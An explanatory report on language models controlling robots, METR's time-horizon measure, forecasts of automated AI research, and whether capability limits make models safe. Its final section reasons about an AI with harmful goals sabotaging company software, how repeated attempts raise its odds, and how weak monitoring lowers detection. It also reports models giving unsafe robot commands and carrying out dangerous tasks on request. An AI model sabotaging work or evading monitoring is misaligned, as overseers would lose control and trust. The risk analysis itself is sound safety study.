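Many roboticists doubt that general models will replace the smaller ones that run on or near a robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that GPT-6 Astra is too slow and does not react well enough to sudden changes. It is also far too large to fit on board, so a robot would probably need a small local model in case the internet connection failed during a task, such as carrying a pan of hot oil.

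Zhang and colleagues planned to run RoboDojo's official test on real robots, but stopped after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave physically unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which broke equipment. Nobody was hurt. The model seemed to the researchers to understand the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

A model can also be dangerous by doing exactly what someone asks. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models controlling a robot arm carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time. This is a weaker argument for specialised models, because a model that only turns instructions into movements would need some other safeguard to make it refuse.

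A general model doesn't have to control the arm while it moves, which is the main reply to the objection about speed. The programs that Claude Opus 5.5 helped write ran without it, so they avoided the model's delay and didn't need a connection to it. A general model can also check the movements that a specialised one proposes. In one test, this raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without new robot data or retraining, according to 虎嗅网. Both arrangements still depend on fast local software.

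Early specialised models were slow too. The largest version of Google's RT-2, from 2023, needed four AI chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement well. By late November, language models ranked first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

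The specialised models succeeded four to five times as often as GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's precision tasks. Those scores date from September, before GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's result on Ember-0, so the gap may have narrowed since. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime to build simulations and produce training data, which could also improve the specialised models.

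## What the limits say about general capability

The roboticists' dispute over GPT-6 Astra is part of a wider disagreement about why capable models fail at tasks people find easy. Researchers and commentators offer four main explanations, which lead to different expectations for the next generation of models.

### Four explanations

Some think that language models lack something basic. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) cites two computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li, who has commented that the models have poor spatial intelligence, and Yann LeCun, who has commented that they don't understand causes and physics well enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, emphasises learning instead. An employee improves over months in a job, whereas a model starts each task with the same training and whatever notes its harness has kept. Patel has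 argued for a year and a half that this makes models less productive at real work.

Others think the models have the ability but can't use it reliably. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does impressive work inside OpenAI and Google, but that the tasks it completes reliably there are far shorter than benchmarks suggest.

The equipment might also make a model look less capable than it is. Berman and colleagues took this view of robots after testing different control interfaces at Anthropic.

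Finally, the task may be too hard for nearly everyone. ThinkAdvisor made this point about trading, noting that most professionally managed funds lag the market. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubts that people could run a vending machine much better than current agents do.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models lack something basic | New models of the same kind keep failing in the same way, whatever their tools |
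| Models have the ability but not the reliability | The same model succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others |
| The interface, speed or prompt hides the ability | The same model does much better with different equipment |
| The task defeats nearly everyone | People also fail under the same conditions, and better models gain little |

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The idea that language models understand too little about the physical world to act in it has held up worst. In July 2026, language models almost always failed when they moved a robot arm's gripper directly. By late November, they led Playground's index of robot control. Isola writes that the old limitations "are starting to melt away". Models still fail at most tasks that need precision, but not necessarily because they misunderstand physics, since a model can identify exactly where a puzzle piece belongs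 and still place it two millimetres off.

Patel's point about learning has held up better. Claude Opus 4.8 held a false belief about its online shop's customers for most of a simulated year, and the store manager Luna needed a person to remind it of its own attendance policy. Saved notes can partly make up for this, as they did when the simulated humanoid played the piano, but they weren't enough for the laundry task.

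Inconsistency explains the failures in long conversations well, since splitting a request across messages harmed the models' consistency much more than their best answers. It explains other failures poorly, because GPT-6 Astra failed all 50 of its attempts to put tubes into a rack, and Claude Opus 5's failures in simulated office work were concentrated on particular tasks.

Better equipment reveals hidden ability, as the adapted harness did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the cursor did for Claude Mythos Preview with a robot arm. But equipment can't explain progress between models that use the same tools, such as GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.5 on the RoboDojo benchmark.

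Task difficulty is a good explanation for the chatbots' failure to beat the market, where the choice of leading model made no measurable difference, but it doesn't explain the heaviest trading losses. It also doesn't explain failures on tasks that people did well, such as those in the online shop and Butter-Bench's household errands.

### General training or robot data

A related question is whether the gains in robotics came from general training or from robot data. If general training was enough, models should keep acquiring physical skills that nobody set out to teach them. If robot data was needed, progress will depend more on which tasks and machines developers collect data for.

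The robot dog experiment is the clearest case for general training, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics. But the experiment mainly tested programming.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is indirect and mixed. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their models for robots. Such training could explain the sudden improvement on RoboDojo, but so could a moderate general improvement. If a task takes 30 steps and any error ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 95% increases the chance of completing the task from less than 1% to 21%.

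GPT-6 Astra could still pick up some objects when researchers reversed the directions of its commands, which suggests that it learned more than a set of memorised movements. However, it did far better on altered LIBERO tasks than on RoboDojo. Familiarity with LIBERO could explain part of that difference, although RoboDojo's tasks may just be harder.

A fair test would use a robot designed after the model's training ended and tasks unlike those in public datasets. Better still, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with robot data and one without. Even then, general and specific training might not be clearly distinct. In *Found in Conversation*, models that practised on maths problems split across several messages also improved at other kinds of task.

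### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely cited measure of general progress in agents. It expresses the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes, on average, half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task. Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

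To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

H₈₀ = H / 4^(1/b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours and, on the same curve, a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

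The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Even if the agent made errors at the same rate per minute on every task, its 80% horizon would be only about a third of its 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which makes the decline more gradual and widens the gap, so the gap doesn't measure unreliability alone.

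### How long the horizon is now

In its original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025), METR put the 50% horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes in March 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes that August. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

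In a November 2026 update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the leading models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months from March 2025. This rate is rough because METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks during that period.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tested. But the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people who had failed a task. An error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons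 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The time people need for the longest tasks is especially uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

The same proportional increase in task length also represents different amounts of progress depending on the starting length. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

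### Long tasks without an automatic check

Most of METR's tasks are software problems that a program can grade, so they may be a poor guide to long tasks without such a check. One reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and so requires a way to score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has driven progress in coding and maths. Developers find it harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

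Automatic checks also help an agent while it works. An agent that writes software can run its tests after every change and fix what it broke. But an agent that runs a shop may wait weeks to learn that a product was a bad choice, and it never finds out how a different one would have sold.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and on knowledge that nobody has written down. The human times are therefore closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

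The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the result was unsurprising.

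Results from workplaces are similarly uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of general capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. The coding result shows that performance varies greatly even within programming, so the lack of automatic checks can't fully explain the unevenness.

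Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how far benchmarks overstate what agents can do. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. When the comparison is limited to the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

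These ratios are less certain than they look. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR. Critics also told Naam that some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The internal horizon may therefore understate the models' ability, but impossible tasks alone probably don't explain a gap of more than thirty times.

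### Robots as tools for general models

Four days after GPT-6 Astra's release, Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote that he expects models to use robots as tools, as they already use calculators, search engines and whole computers. The model would act "as the puppeteer of a robot body".

Most robots today run their own software, which engineers adapt to each type of machine. Making a robot more intelligent is therefore slow and deliberate, and researchers still disagree about which methods to use. A general model runs in an existing data centre and isn't specific to any machine. To connect it to a robot, a manufacturer would only have to give it access to the robot's sensors and motors. Isola suggests that a software update could do this without new chips or sensors, and that a model might control a car as easily as a factory arm.

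The main change would then be how quickly intelligence spread to existing machines, even if none of them became as good as a specialised robot. When Isola was writing, robots controlled by language models were still far less capable than dedicated systems. He adds that both the models' reasoning and the internet connection slow replies, and that using an unproven method is dangerous where failures could hurt people. He suspects engineers can overcome these limitations. He also warns that hackers could exploit the connection between model and robot.

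Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is an early step in this direction for laboratory instruments. But a model connected to a machine may still control it poorly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed to direct a humanoid's legs in detail. Old machines with good built-in controllers are therefore likely to benefit first. The cost of failed attempts could also slow adoption.

### Patel's change of mind

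Some forecasters think AI will soon overcome most of its remaining limits by speeding up its own development. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

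Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, a model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models more capable. They can test these methods by experiment, even if nobody understands why they work.

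Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Patel still believes models lack basic learning abilities, and says people who expect GPT-6 to take over all office work are wrong. The two positions are compatible if AI researchers can do without those abilities, or if automated research soon supplies them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects limitations such as the need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

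In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an explosive acceleration will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep producing much better AI with roughly the same computing power and data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that this cycle would continue for long.

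Failures with robots are weak evidence in this dispute, because an AI can improve a training method without doing physical tasks. Erdil himself expects models to control robots in simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year. METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful evaluation is more relevant, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. It suggests that models still need people to decide what is worth testing, even if they can run the experiments.

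### Limited capability as a safety argument

Developers have also used models' limits as evidence that the models are safe. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, even if it has harmful goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted a version of this argument for Claude Opus 4, agreeing that the risk was low partly because the model's abilities were limited.

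Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers harm from *misalignment*, where a model's behaviour or goals depart from what its developers intended. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

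This support weakens as models improve, most obviously because they can do more harm, but also because it becomes harder to show what they can't do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR therefore judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

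Other kinds of evidence are weaker substitutes for a clear test result. In its February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the survey didn't adequately support this conclusion. In March, METR (2026) judged the same model unlikely to commit sabotage, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. Such evidence arrives only after release and is a weak guide to the next model. By November, METR still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

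A limit can also disappear quickly. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Robot control changed greatly within weeks of that report. A better harness can have a similar effect without any change to the model, so a safety assessment may become outdated even if the developer releases nothing new.

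The models' most visible limits also may not be the ones that prevent harm. To sabotage a company's software, a model would need programming skill, which is a strength of these models, but it wouldn't need to be able to handle plates. It might not need to be reliable either. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

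Unreliability offers more protection if someone notices the failures. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of exposing the model, and exposure ends the attack, the chance that the model ever succeeds drops to about 18%. But that protection depends on monitoring as well as on the model's limits, and Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from examples in the internal report that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
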